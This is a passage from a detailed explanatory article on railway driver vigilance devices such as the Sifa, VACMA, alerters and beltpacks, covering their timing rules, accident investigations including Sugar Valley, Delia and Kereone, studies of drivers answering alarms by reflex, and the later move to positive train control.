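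A valve or a switch gives the same signal for an alert foot, an unconscious leg and a worn brake shoe.

Both railways already had a better safeguard than the pedal. At Hinton, it was on the second locomotive. In Sydney, several other types of train had vigilance devices before 2003, and the operator fitted them to the Tangaras after the accident. A study for the public inquiry found that the kind already used on Sydney's intercity trains would have prevented the derailment. Calculations suggested that the train might have stayed upright on that curve at up to 110 km/h, 7 km/h below its actual speed. Emergency brakes would have removed that excess in a few seconds and kept slowing the train before the next, sharper curve.

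Even so, the investigators did not consider a vigilance device a complete substitute for a dead man's control. Only devices that adjust to the train's speed and the driver's actions could complete their cycle in under a minute, and on another stretch of line a train might reach overturning speed sooner than that.

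## Devices that ask the driver for a regular response

Vigilance devices require a change, such as the driver releasing a pedal and pressing it again. A brick can hold a pedal down but cannot do this, so the change normally has to come from someone who can still move.

A timed device reacts with a delay because it does nothing until its interval has run out. A shorter interval reduces the delay but interrupts an alert driver more often. European railways have mostly combined the timer with a pedal or button that the driver also holds. North American railways have let the ordinary movements of driving restart the timer.

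### Pedals that the driver must also release

The German device is the Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or "safety driving circuit". The driver works it with a pedal, a large push button or both. The common version follows these steps:

1. The driver holds the pedal or button down for 30 seconds, then briefly lets it up, which restarts the timer.
2. If he has not let it up after 30 seconds, a light comes on.
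3. If he still does nothing, an alarm sounds for a few seconds.
4. After another short period without a response, the device stops the train.

A driver who releases the Sifa only once every 30 seconds, the longest interval allowed, does so about 120 times an hour. A second version also measures the distance travelled since the last release, because a fast train goes much farther in 30 seconds than a slow one. Before taking a train out, drivers have to test that the Sifa brakes it.

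The French system, VACMA, also makes the driver release and press a pedal at intervals. It is named for its other function, checking that he keeps the pedal pressed in between. Aboukhalil considers VACMA more sensitive to drowsiness than a plain dead man's pedal, but says it interferes with the driver's other tasks and adds to his workload.

When a driver's leg goes limp, this kind of pedal responds through its holding half if the foot slips off, and through its timer if the foot stays on, as it probably did at Waterfall. But a sleeping driver can sometimes keep working the pedal. After several serious accidents in which this happened, East Germany's railway introduced the Sifa 86, which required the driver to press a button when a light came on at random times and distances.

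### A French train that stopped without its driver

At about 19:21 on 24 December 2024, the vigilance system on a high-speed train from Paris to Saint-Étienne opened the circuit breakers and emptied the brake pipe, which cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. The train was carrying 393 passengers at 255 km/h (158 mph), and it stopped in 2,320 metres. BEA-TT, the French land transport accident investigator, gives these details in its notice *Chute sur la voie du conducteur d’un TGV en marche* ("Driver's fall onto the track from a moving TGV"). The Connexion's *TGV’s urgent stop system prevents catastrophe in France* identifies the system as VACMA.

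The system also sent a radio alarm to the control centre in Lyon and set off the emergency light signal at the front of the train. Controllers called the driver by radio and got no answer, so they allowed one of the on-board staff to go to the front power car, where the cab was empty. Police and firefighters found the driver's body about 2,000 metres behind the train, and BEA-TT's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes the death as a suicide.

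A vigilance system stopped this train, but its timer probably played no part. The train was travelling at 71 metres per second. If a 30-second timer had run out before the brakes came on, the train would have stopped more than four kilometres from the driver. It stopped about two kilometres from him, so the brakes must have come on within seconds of his leaving the cab. That fits the holding half of VACMA, although BEA-TT's notice does not specify which half acted.

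Published cases of a timer stopping a train whose driver was asleep or unconscious are hard to find, probably because a safe stop rarely leads to an inquiry.

The Connexion wrote that VACMA probably saved the passengers' lives. SNCF, the operator, made the more modest claim that it "worked exactly as planned", according to The Independent's *Hundreds of passengers saved by emergency stop system*. SNCF's claim is safer because the line also has a speed-control system that intervenes if a train goes too fast for its signals. Without VACMA, the train would have kept going with nobody in the cab, but it might not have crashed.

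BEA-TT sent SNCF its final report in December 2025, with six recommendations on medical checks, contact with drivers at the start of a shift, training and documents for on-board staff, decisions in the national operations centre, and the conduct of inquiries. SNCF (2026) replied to each in March. None of the recommendations concerns the vigilance system, which had stopped the train in little more than a minute. The train then stood on the line for nearly five hours, until police allowed two replacement drivers to continue the journey.

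### Letting the work of driving restart the timer

The first timed devices in North American cabs used a switch on the control panel rather than a pedal. According to Aboukhalil, the driver had to press it within a fixed period. If he did not, a light flashed, then an alarm sounded, and then a penalty brake stopped the train. The period had to be short to leave enough distance for braking, so the light came on often and drivers found it a nuisance.

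Most of those alarms went off while the driver was awake and busy, so engineers looked for signs of alertness in what he was already doing. One early system had a copper mesh antenna in the driver's seat, and his movements changed its electrical properties enough to restart a 20-second timer. If he did not move in that time, the device gave a warning, and about ten seconds later it cut the engine to idle and applied the penalty brake. This design could give a warning to an alert driver who was sitting still to watch the track, and a sleeping driver could restart the timer by shifting in his seat.

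Train Sentry I, an alerter from the American manufacturer Pulse Electronics, monitored the controls instead. It had switches on the throttle, brakes, horn, bell and sander, which drops sand on the rails for grip. Whenever the driver used one of these controls, the timer restarted. The reset safety control that Canadian National had on about a quarter of its locomotives before the Hinton collision worked the same way.

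Activity-based reset prevents alarms while the driver is busy, for example when braking for a station, so the alarms come on quiet stretches. On the long climb before Hinton, a driver would have had little reason to touch the controls, so he would have had to press the button at every alarm. Drivers on such stretches press it so often that some can do it half asleep.

The switches can also fail, or register a weight as a press. Aboukhalil reports that a driver could defeat certain types of device by hanging a set of keys on the reset switch, much as a brick could hold down a pedal.

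### How far a train runs after its driver falls asleep

Later versions of Train Sentry shortened the interval as the train went faster. Aboukhalil gives the formula as

$$t = \frac{K}{v}$$

where $t$ is the interval in seconds, $v$ is the speed in miles per hour and $K$ is a constant. If $K$ is 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour, the train covers exactly one mile in each interval. At 40 mph the interval is 90 seconds, and at 60 mph it is 60 seconds. The formula would give very long intervals at low speeds, so at 30 mph and below the device keeps to a fixed 120 seconds.

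With a fixed timer, a faster train travels farther before the alarm sounds. At 60 mph, a train with a 90-second timer would travel a mile and a half.

The worst case is a driver who falls asleep just after a reset, because the train then runs the whole mile before the alarm starts. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R16W0242* (2018) quotes the usual standard for the alarm, which comes from the Association of American Railroads, an industry body: ten seconds of sound that grows louder, then ten seconds at a constant volume. The train then travels its braking distance before it stops.

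The table adds up the three distances for a freight train that can stop from 55 mph in one mile. The average freight train needs slightly more, according to Operation Lifesaver's figure.

| Speed | Before the alarm | During 20 seconds of alarm | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 1.00 mile | 0.22 mile | 0.53 mile | 1.75 miles |
| 60 mph | 1.00 mile | 0.33 mile | 1.19 miles | 2.52 miles |

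At Hinton, the first signal that told the driver to slow down stood about two and a half miles before the junction. A device with these settings would have left almost no margin if a driver at 60 mph had fallen asleep at that signal just after a reset.

A driver may fall asleep at any point in the interval, so on average the train runs about half a mile less than the table shows. A lighter train also stops in a shorter distance. At the British timetable rate, a passenger train at 60 mph would stop within about 1.7 miles, including the mile it covers before the alarm starts. Shortening the interval helps such a train much more than improving its brakes.

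The formula keeps only the first column constant. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the total still rises as the train goes faster. Stopping the 60 mph freight train within the same 1.75 miles as the slower one would require cutting the interval from 60 seconds to about 14. The driver would then face an alarm about four times a minute, the nuisance that activity-based reset was meant to remove.

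### The American rule

US federal law now sets the interval. The requirement, section 229.140 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Safety Standards* (2012). The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, later amended the paragraph on intervals in response to petitions. The formula in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) is the same as in the copy that FindLaw updated in January 2025:

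$$t = \frac{2400}{v}$$

This gives 60 seconds at 40 mph and 40 seconds at 60 mph. The train covers two-thirds of a mile in each interval instead of a mile, so the totals in the table fall to about 1.4 and 2.2 miles. The rule allows the setting to be off by up to ten seconds, and at 60 mph ten extra seconds would cancel half of the improvement over the older formula. Below 20 mph the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds, a range centered on the 120 seconds that the formula gives at 20 mph.

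The rule first covered locomotives that entered service on or after 10 June 2013, and since 1 January 2017 it has covered older ones too. It applies only to the controlling locomotive, from which the crew drives, and only if the train runs faster than 25 mph. Passenger equipment comes under the separate rule that leaves the timing to each railroad.

After the Hinton inquiry, Canada required a reset safety control on all locomotives built since 1986. The American rule came about 25 years later but did not exempt old locomotives.

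Under the American rule, six actions must restart the timer:

- moving the throttle;
- moving the handle of the dynamic brake, which slows the train with its own motors;
- sounding the horn;
- ringing the bell;
- moving the handle of the automatic brake, which works on the whole train;
- pressing down the handle of the locomotive's separate brake to release it.

The locomotive must also have a manual reset button. At least three of the six automatic resets must work at any time, so a locomotive can legally run with half of them broken. Broken resets make false alarms more frequent but do not stop the device from braking the train. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* gives federal inspectors further guidance on requiring a manual reset under the clause that covers the horn.

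On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, the driver must see a visual warning at least five seconds before the alarm sounds, so an attentive driver can respond before it does. Before a train leaves its first terminal, someone must also test the device by letting the timer run out until the penalty brake comes on. This test would have exposed most of the 750 disabled pedals that Canadian inspectors found in 1985, if crews had carried it out.

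### Trains with nobody in the cab

Canada's rule gives little detail on timing. It requires a device that cuts the power and makes a full service brake application if the driver "becomes inattentive or incapacitated". This penalty brake application empties the brake pipe but leaves each car's emergency reservoir full. After the train stops, the driver must recharge the pipe before moving again.

Some of these devices also guard a parked train. If the train begins to roll, they stay silent for about ten seconds, give alarms for 20 seconds, and then brake. After a runaway oil train killed 47 people at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, Canada's transport department accepted this feature as one of several extra ways to secure a parked train.

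A vigilance control failed to stop a train at Estevan, Saskatchewan, on 29 November 2016. The driver of a parked ballast train had gone outside to inspect a passing freight train. He came back into the cab for a paper towel, knocked the brake handle to the release position without noticing, and went out again. Only the locomotive's own brakes still held the train, and snow and ice had probably made them less effective. About two minutes later the train began to creep forward. The driver climbed back in and braked, but his train rolled about 80 feet and hit the other train. Nobody was hurt.

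The device reacted only if the pressure in the locomotive's brakes fell below 25 pounds per square inch or the train reached 2.5 mph. The pressure was 27 pounds per square inch and the train had averaged 0.8 mph, so neither condition was met. The manufacturer had specified 0.5 mph for the speed trigger. Canadian Pacific, which owned the locomotive, had discovered the discrepancy in tests six months earlier but had not changed the setting.

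A lower setting might not have been enough either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated that a similar train on that slope would roll 62 feet before the penalty brake came on if the setting were 0.5 mph, 213 feet if it were 1 mph, and 1,200 feet if it were 2.5 mph. Even with the lowest setting, the Estevan train would have had only about 18 feet left to stop. The train would cover more than half of those 62 feet before reaching 0.5 mph, and the rest, at least 22 feet, during the 30-second delay before braking. That delay gives a driver time to respond, but it only wastes time if the cab is empty.

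The device also depends on the brakes. In tests for the Lac-Mégantic inquiry, air leaked from the brake pipe until the pressure fell from about 90 pounds per square inch to 21. The device then acted as designed, but the brakes did not come on because too little air remained to signal the cars.

In some rail yards, the driver controls the locomotive by radio from the ground. Canadian National began doing this at its Symington Yard in Winnipeg in 1989, with a controller that the operator wears on his belt. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R95W0291* describes how this beltpack checks on him:

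- **Tilt:** if the pack leans more than 45 degrees for over a second, an alarm sounds. If he has not righted it within three seconds, the locomotive makes an emergency brake application. He can extend the limit to 60 seconds when he has to bend down between cars to couple them.
- **Inactivity:** if he leaves the controls untouched for 60 seconds, an alarm sounds. The brakes then come on unless he presses a reset button or changes a control.

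The tilt switch works like a dead man's handle, since an operator who collapses will usually tip the pack over. It can stop the train much sooner than the inactivity timer. The system must also brake if the radio link fails, because the operator can then no longer stop the train himself.

At about 2:30 a.m. on 5 November 1995, an operator at Symington was using a beltpack to push 85 cars towards himself at just under 10 mph when the link dropped out. The emergency brakes came on, as designed. The jolt broke a cracked part of the coupling on the eleventh car, and the train separated. The operator was about a mile from the break, and a road bridge blocked his view. He heard an automated message that communications had been interrupted. He reset the system from his beltpack and, about five minutes after the stop, began to push again.

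The locomotives ran into the cars they had left behind, derailed some of them and kept pushing until the wreckage blocked the next track, where a second radio-controlled train hit it. Nobody was hurt, although the first train included tank cars of liquefied gas.

Company instructions required an inspection after a stop like this one. But the yard's radio links had failed repeatedly in the two weeks before the accident, and staff had learned from the inspections after such stops to blame the radio equipment rather than the train. The operator was right that the radio had failed, but the emergency stop had also broken his train.

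## Drivers who answered the alarm while drowsy or asleep

Designers of timed devices assumed that a driver who answered the alarm was awake, but a driver can press the button while half asleep. The radio operator at Symington, by contrast, was awake when he reset his locomotive but no longer looked for the cause of each stop.

### How the press becomes a reflex

An alerter always gives the same warning and accepts the same answer. The alarm carries no information about the train or the track, and a press is never the wrong answer, so the driver has nothing to work out. People soon stop needing to pay attention to an action they repeat under these conditions, which is why some switch off an alarm clock and later don't remember it.

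Drivers also get a lot of practice at answering the alarm. Aboukhalil writes that a driver who makes no other control movement presses the button once per mile, or about once a minute at normal speed. On a quiet line that could mean nearly 500 presses in an eight-hour shift. He writes that the response becomes so automatic that drivers still make it when they are drowsy or in a light sleep.

Aboukhalil also mentions anecdotal reports of drivers making button-pushing movements while asleep in bed at home, citing a 2000 work by Haworth and colleagues. He gives no names or numbers, and stories like this are easy to repeat without checking. Even if they are true, they show only that the habit is strong. To keep a train running, a sleeping driver must also press the right control within seconds of the alarm.

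Dr Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep loss, gave better support for the idea when he testified about a 1988 rail collision in Pennsylvania. The NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991) summarises his evidence. During a microsleep, a person responds only to things that are very intense, very unusual or particularly meaningful, and may never know they were asleep. But they can still tell sounds and lights apart, and can respond by reflex to one they know well. An alerter is very familiar to a driver and always requires the same response.

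The light that flashes before the whistle sounds may make it easier for a driver to answer the alarm while drowsy or asleep. According to the NTSB, the light is strong enough in a dark cab for a sleeping driver to see through closed eyelids. If he answers it by reflex, he never hears the whistle that might have woken him.

Drivers who are fully awake also learn to answer without thinking. In an Italian case, a driver missed a stop signal although he had pressed a button to acknowledge a warning about it. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) summarises the research, which Pasquini, Rizzo and Save published in 2004. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button to silence the warning as soon as it sounded, and many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the warning. The researchers blamed the warnings, which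 were usually uninformative or inaccurate.

### Two tests in simulators

By 1983 the NTSB had been asking the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) for a rule on alerters for ten years. The FRA replied that it could not judge the need for one until it had finished evaluating the devices on a research simulator in Illinois. In July 1990 it published *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990), which reports a test from that simulator.

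Sixteen working freight drivers from the Soo Line Railroad each drove the same simulated route four times, twice in a row on each of two days. Each run took about an hour and a half. On one day the cab had new equipment, which consisted of an alerter that reset when the driver used the ordinary controls or a button, and a foot pedal for the bell, horn and emergency brake. On the other day the cab did not have this equipment, so the researchers could compare each driver with himself. They also varied whether the drivers had rested.

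The researchers did not measure alertness directly. They scored how well each man drove, using his handling of the brakes and throttle, the forces between the cars and his signals at level crossings, and assumed that a less alert driver would score worse. The average scores were nearly identical:

| | With the equipment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80.1% | 80.4% |
| Not rested | 79.5% | 80.7% |

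Overall, drivers scored 79.8 per cent with the equipment and 80.5 per cent without it. The alerter sounded more often when they had not rested, but they always answered within the 23 seconds allowed, so it never triggered a penalty brake.

This doesn't show that alerters are ineffective. Rested drivers scored only 0.15 points higher than unrested ones, so either the unrested drivers were not very tired or the score could not detect their tiredness. The researchers had planned to test men who had just come off duty, but the drivers thought the law on working hours ruled this out. "Not rested" therefore came to mean at least four hours of work or simulator driving beforehand.

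The route also had 103 level crossings in about 64 miles. At 50 mph, a train reaches one about every 45 seconds, and sounding the horn for a crossing resets the alerter. The drivers' work was much less monotonous than the long climb before Hinton.

Rohter and Jacobius presented their figures as data for others to analyse and did not claim to have shown whether the device worked. The most useful result is that unrested drivers set off more alarms, which suggests that tired drivers move the controls less, as an alerter is designed to detect. But the test does not show how awake the drivers were when they answered.

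The FRA funded another simulator study between 2019 and 2022. Ozdemir and colleagues had nine drivers each operate a simulated freight train for four to six hours to see whether they became habituated to the alarms, responding less as the alarms repeated. The researchers played unfamiliar tones at intervals, since a new sound should revive a response that has faded, and compared reaction times to the alerter before and after. They reviewed more than 43 hours of video and found no habituation. They recommended repeating the study on real locomotives.

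This result is compatible with reflex acknowledgement. A habituated driver responds late or not at all, but one who presses by reflex would have normal reaction times. To tell him from an alert driver, the researchers would need to know whether he had noticed anything else at that moment, such as a signal.

### Sugar Valley, 1990

At about 3:13 a.m. on 9 August 1990, a 70-car Norfolk Southern freight train passed a red signal at the end of a siding near Sugar Valley, Georgia, and hit another freight train nearly head-on. The collision killed the train's conductor, who was beside the driver, and both the driver and conductor of the other train. The driver who passed the signal survived. The recording of his control movements was also intact.

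He testified that he had seen the red signal and called it out to the conductor, who repeated it. He next remembered seeing the signal and the headlight of the other train, and thought he must have nodded off in between. He had been awake for more than 17 hours. He had also just spent three nights sleeping at normal hours after weeks of night work, so his body was no longer used to being awake at three in the morning. He had entered the siding at 38 mph, where the limit was 25, which the NTSB took as a sign that he was already struggling to stay awake. He needed only to shut the throttle to stop in time. When the railway tried this with a similar train, it coasted to a stop about 200 feet before the signal.

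The locomotive had an alerter, which worked normally when the railway tested it afterwards. At that speed it gave no warning for 60 seconds after each reset, then flashed a light for about ten seconds and sounded a whistle for ten more. Without another reset, the penalty brake applied 87 to 90 seconds after the last one. The driver said the alerter had gone off about halfway along the siding and that he had reset it.

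The investigators believed the driver had probably reset the timer again in his sleep. The last recorded control movement, a small throttle reduction, came about 2,500 feet before the point of collision. At the train's average speed of 27 mph, the light should have started to flash 2,376 feet after that movement. The investigators reasoned that he must have reacted to it, perhaps by touching the wiper switch, which also reset the timer.

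The investigators' own figures do not support this. The driver applied the emergency brake 361 feet before the collision, so he was awake by then. He had moved the throttle about 2,140 feet, or roughly 54 seconds, earlier. The warning light was not due for another six seconds, though the distances are approximate and it may just have started. The penalty brake was still about half a minute away, so the driver could have slept for all 54 seconds and the train would have kept moving without him touching anything.

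The lapse may have been even shorter. In tests, crews could first read that signal from 1,385 feet away, which the train would have covered in about 35 seconds. The formal finding is only that the driver "could have" cancelled the alerter by reflex while asleep, a more cautious claim than the argument for it. Sugar Valley is therefore weak evidence for reflex acknowledgement, but better evidence that a driver can fall asleep, miss the moment when he has to act, and wake before a timer runs out.

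### The request for a better alerter

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the head of the FRA, said that drivers had often tampered with older alerters because the devices interrupted them or got in the way of their work. The newer kind was less of a nuisance, but a driver could reset it without conscious thought. The NTSB wanted a device that needed a cognitive response, one the driver had to think about. The formal recommendation, R-91-26, was vaguer, asking the FRA to "explore the parameters of an optimum alerter system for locomotives" as part of its work on fatigue.

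The FRA began research on an addition to existing alerters that would stop a dozing driver from resetting them, and approved money for a prototype and tests. Then the contractor withdrew, saying there was no market for the device because positive train control, which enforces signals and speed limits whatever the driver does, was coming. In August 1997 the FRA told the NTSB that it would spend no more of its scarce resources on the recommendation and asked the NTSB to close it. The FRA argued that a joint project with railways and unions was addressing the causes of fatigue, and that positive train control would prevent this kind of collision.

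The FRA's technical argument was good. A train control system would have stopped the Sugar Valley train whether its driver was asleep, distracted or mistaken about the signal, while a better alerter would have helped only if he was asleep for long enough. The NTSB agreed that train control would have prevented the collision, and nobody had yet shown that the device the NTSB was asking for would work.

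The NTSB and the FRA disagreed about how long the railways would have to wait for train control. In November 1997 the NTSB replied that train control would not spread fast enough in the foreseeable future to make a better alerter unnecessary, and it closed R-91-26 as "Unacceptable Action". The contractor's reason for withdrawing was also weaker than it looked, because the FRA could have created a market by requiring the device.

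### Delia, 1997

Six weeks before the FRA's letter, at about 2:15 a.m. on 2 July 1997, another driver ran through a siding without stopping, near Delia, Kansas. The Union Pacific freight train passed the red signal at the end of the siding at about 15 mph and struck the side of a train travelling at 68 mph on the main line. The driver died, and the emergency services evacuated about 1,500 people because the burning wreckage included containers of hazardous materials.

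His locomotive had no alerter, but it had a device that sounded an alarm whenever the train passed a signal more restrictive than the last, and applied the brakes if the driver did not acknowledge the alarm within eight seconds. The NTSB's *Collision between Union Pacific Freight Trains MKSNP-01 and ZSEME-29 near Delia, Kansas* (1999) concludes that he must have answered two of these alarms on the way to the siding. The next alarm came more than nine minutes later, when the train passed the red signal. He did not answer it, and the brakes came on too late.

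The driver had been awake for about 18 hours and was on his first trip after 17 days' holiday. The conductor had gone to the lavatory about 20 minutes earlier, so nobody else was watching the track. The crew of the other train called him by radio several times and flashed their headlight, but got no answer. When they sounded their horn for a road crossing, his lights dimmed. The NTSB thought the horn had probably woken him, and that he was too disoriented to realise he had to brake.

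If the driver had touched no other control, an alerter set like the one at Sugar Valley would have flashed its light about nine times while the train was in the siding. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) claims only that an alerter "may have" woken him in time to stop, or at least to save himself. This caution is reasonable because he could have answered all nine flashes by reflex. However, he did not answer the last signal alarm, which makes it more likely that an alerter would have woken him or stopped the train. During the long silence in the siding, a timer would have had far more time to work than it had at Sugar Valley.

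The letter repeated the earlier request in stronger terms. Recommendation R-99-53 asked the FRA to require "a cognitive alerter system that cannot be reset by reflex action" on every locomotive using a line without train control. Delia was weak support for this request. The locomotive had no alerter at all, so the case supported fitting an ordinary one but gave little evidence on whether a cognitive one would do better.

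### An alerter that sets a small task

*Effectiveness of Cognitive-Based and Conventional Alerters for Locomotive Engineers* (Dattel, Popkin and Pollard, 2002) compared a conventional locomotive alerter with one that required a simple mental task. Four university students did tests of sustained attention for four or eight hours, once during the day and once at night. Each student had the conventional alerter in one session and the mental-task alerter in the other.

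The researchers measured the students' reaction times and the percentage of time their eyes were closed, a common sign of drowsiness. In the night sessions, the students reacted more slowly and their eyes were closed more of the time. With the cognitive alerter, their eyes were closed less at night, and they reacted faster during the day.

This result is encouraging but very weak. Each student used one alerter by day and the other at night, so the night comparison was between different people, probably two in each group. One student who coped unusually well without sleep could have produced the difference. The participants were not train drivers, and the study did not test whether someone half asleep could do the mental task.

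Dattel and colleagues described this as the first of three phases, but results from the other two are hard to find. Aboukhalil, who worked with Popkin and Pollard's research centre, reported in 2006 that the centre's tests had found several new alerting devices ineffective on their own, partly because they weren't designed for locomotive cabs. The devices he gives as examples track the driver's head or eyes, and he does not say whether the tests included a cognitive alerter.

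A cognitive alerter also has drawbacks that this experiment could not measure. If the device shows two numbers and the driver must press the button beside the larger one, he has to look away from the track, and he will sometimes answer wrongly while wide awake. He may learn to do an easy task with little thought, but a hard one gives him a reason to tamper with the device, as drivers did with the older alerters. Letting ordinary control movements reset the device would spare him most of the questions, but some of the resets would then again require no thought.

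### How the dispute ended

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) eventually required alerters, though not cognitive ones. After two freight trains collided at Anding, Mississippi, in July 2005, the NTSB again listed the lack of an alerter among the contributing causes. A working group advising the FRA on locomotive safety later discussed alerters but could not agree, so the FRA wrote its own proposal and included it in the 2012 rule.

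That rule did not meet the request in R-99-53, because a driver can press the reset button or nudge the throttle by reflex. The early warning light the rule requires on new locomotives may also let a sleeping driver respond before the alarm sounds.

The NTSB maintained its objection. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* (2015), a trade news report, describes the NTSB's urgent recommendations that the FRA and three industry associations make sure alerters work as intended. The NTSB had found that a crew could reset the timer with actions that did not show anyone was paying attention.

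### What timed devices catch and what they miss

A timed device is most reliable when a driver has collapsed or left the cab, because he cannot press anything. It will then stop the train, though perhaps not before the next hazard. It should also work for most drivers in deep sleep, by waking them or braking the train, and would probably have helped in the Delia case.

An alerter is much less reliable when the driver is drowsy but can still find the button. Nobody knows how often drowsy drivers answer the alarm. The evidence consists of Tepas's testimony, Aboukhalil's account of what drivers do, and investigators' reconstructions, and no study described here recorded a driver's brain activity while he answered an alerter. Sleepy drivers probably do sometimes answer by reflex, because the response is so well practised. It is less certain that they can keep doing so for long, since each press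 has to come within a few seconds of the alarm and a driver who fell more deeply asleep would stop responding.

A timer also misses lapses that are shorter than its interval, as happened at Sugar Valley. Shortening the interval would catch more of them, but it would give every driver more practice at answering without thinking. The device does not help when the driver is awake but makes a mistake. Luciano, who took the curve at Malbone Street at five times the limit, would have reset an alerter each time he moved the controls.

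There is no reliable figure for how many accidents these devices have prevented. Safe stops rarely lead to an inquiry. A driver who wakes at the whistle, presses the button and carries on leaves even less trace, because his press looks the same as any other and he has good reason not to mention it. Investigators therefore see the failures but almost none of the successes, so a count of crashes on trains with alerters cannot give a success rate.

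Comparing railways or periods doesn't solve the problem either, because railways that fitted alerters were often changing their signals, crew sizes and working hours at about the same time. In the United States, the rule has covered nearly all lead freight locomotives on faster trains since 2017, which leaves few trains without the device for comparison. In 2006 Aboukhalil found no sign that anyone was measuring how well locomotive alerters worked, and wrote that manufacturers seemed to develop them without formally testing their sensitivity or reliability.

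Railways could collect better data. The equipment in the 1990 simulator test was meant to include a unit that logged the time and place of each alarm and penalty brake for managers. Such logs from a whole fleet would show how often drivers fail to answer. Investigators would then have to find out what each driver had been doing, since a penalty brake can also happen when a driver has left his seat or is slow to reach the button. They would also have to judge whether the train would have crashed without the brake, which depends on the next signal, the next curve and whether the driver would have woken by himself.

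## Train control and driver monitoring up to 2026

An acknowledgement is good evidence that someone in the cab can still move, but weak evidence that they have read the last signal. Engineers have tried to address this with two kinds of system. Train control systems brake the train before it exceeds a limit, whether or not the driver is paying attention. Driver monitoring systems check the driver's eyes or body for signs of sleep, so they do not depend on hand movements.

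### Control movements that proved little

In August 2014 two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on near Hoxie, Arkansas, at about half past two in the morning. The two crew members of one train had run past signals that required them to stop, and both died. The NTSB concluded that they had probably fallen asleep. Their locomotive had an alerter and a horn sequencer, which sounds the whole pattern of blasts for a level crossing after a single press. The NTSB found that the sequencer also reset the alerter, so one press could restart the timer repeatedly without any further action by the crew.

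Removing that link fixes the fault at Hoxie, but control movements can mislead even when the driver makes every one of them. On 2 August 2024 a freight train in New Zealand passed two red signals at Kereone, a place on a single-track line where trains can pass each other. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Rail inquiry RO-2024-104* (2026) reconstructs the driver's last two minutes before the first of them:

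1. At 11:42:11 the driver sounded the horn to greet someone beside the line.
2. At 11:42:34 the train passed a yellow signal, which meant that the next one was red. The driver then opened the throttle to hold the train's speed on a climb.
3. At 11:43:57 the train passed the red signal at 51 km/h. The driver sounded the horn again, stood up and waved to the operator of a maintenance truck on the parallel track.

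The truck had left the main line about three and a half minutes earlier. When the train controller called, the driver reported having seen clear signals all the way, but tests found the signals working correctly. The driver had checked the day's traffic information and expected to meet no other traffic. A radio conversation about the truck would have corrected that expectation, but the driver was texting at the time and very likely missed it. The investigators thought the driver probably saw clear signals because the driver expected them.

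The American rule requires an alerter to reset when the driver uses the horn or the throttle, among other controls. The investigators list vigilance devices among the existing precautions of KiwiRail, the state-owned operator, but their explanation does not depend on the device in this cab. If it worked like an American alerter, the driver's actions would have reset it, and the driver would probably have answered any alarm promptly.

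A similar case had occurred that February at Cora Lynn, on another New Zealand line. According to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Rail inquiry RO-2024-101* (2025), the driver of a 1,900-tonne coal train radioed the driver of an oncoming train and learned that it was waiting in the loop ahead, which meant that the signal at the entrance would be red. Seventy-two seconds later the coal train passed that signal at 44 km/h. The track happened to be set for the main line, so the trains did not collide. The driver, who trained other drivers, could not explain the mistake. The investigators judged it about as likely as not that the after-effects of COVID-19 had caused it. A timer would have had little to react to here either, since the driver had been talking on the radio a minute before.

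### Stopping the train whatever the driver does

American positive train control systems differ in their equipment, but the usual sequence is this:

1. A computer on the locomotive works out where the train is, from satellite positioning and the turning of the wheels or from transponders between the rails.
2. It receives the limits that apply ahead, such as the end of the track the train may use, a speed restriction or a group of people working on the line.
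3. It calculates how far the train needs to slow down or stop, given its speed, its weight and the gradient.
4. It warns the driver as the last safe point for braking approaches. If the driver does not slow down enough, it makes a penalty brake application.

The distance in the third step comes from the braking formula for the dead man's control, with one addition:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2 - u^2}{2a}$$

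Here $u$ is the speed the train must have reached at the limit, which is zero at a red signal, and $t$ is only the time the brakes take to act. Plotting the highest permitted speed against the distance remaining gives the braking curve. Ignoring the brake delay and any safety margin, a freight train that can stop from 55 mph in one mile needs about half a mile to slow from 50 mph to 30 mph for a curve in the track.

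An alerter measures from the driver's last action, regardless of where the next hazard is. With the American timing, the same train at 60 mph could run 2.2 miles after that action, so it would stop safely only if the signal was farther away than that. Train control works out where braking must begin by measuring back from the signal, so it would have treated the sleeping driver at Sugar Valley and the waving driver at Kereone the same way.

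In 1997 the NTSB predicted a long wait for train control. Congress made train control compulsory in 2008, a month after a commuter train driver who had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. By the end of 2020, train control was working on all the lines the law covered.

New Zealand has some evidence of how much such systems help. Auckland's commuter trains run under the European Train Control System, a counterpart of the American systems, and in 2024 they passed 0.77 red signals per million kilometres. KiwiRail's main-line trains passed 3.2 per million kilometres in 2025, against a target of 1.0. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission treats Auckland's figure as a sign of what such a system can do. That is plausible, but commuter and long-distance freight trains differ in their routes, their drivers' hours and the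 number of signals they meet. Comparing Auckland's rate before and after it adopted the system would give better evidence. The investigators' judgement about Kereone has stronger support. They were virtually certain that the European system would have stopped the train before it reached a point where it could hit anything, but thought it only likely that the system would have kept the train from passing the first red signal.

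### What train control does not cover

Train control enforces only the limits in its data, which do not usually cover a car stuck on a level crossing, as at Valhalla in 2015, a fallen tree, or a broken rail that the signals have not detected. When a train has permission to creep past a red signal behind another train, train control can hold it to the maximum speed for that movement, but the driver still has to see the train in front and stop short of it. If the equipment fails on the way, the rules allow the train to continue under restrictions.

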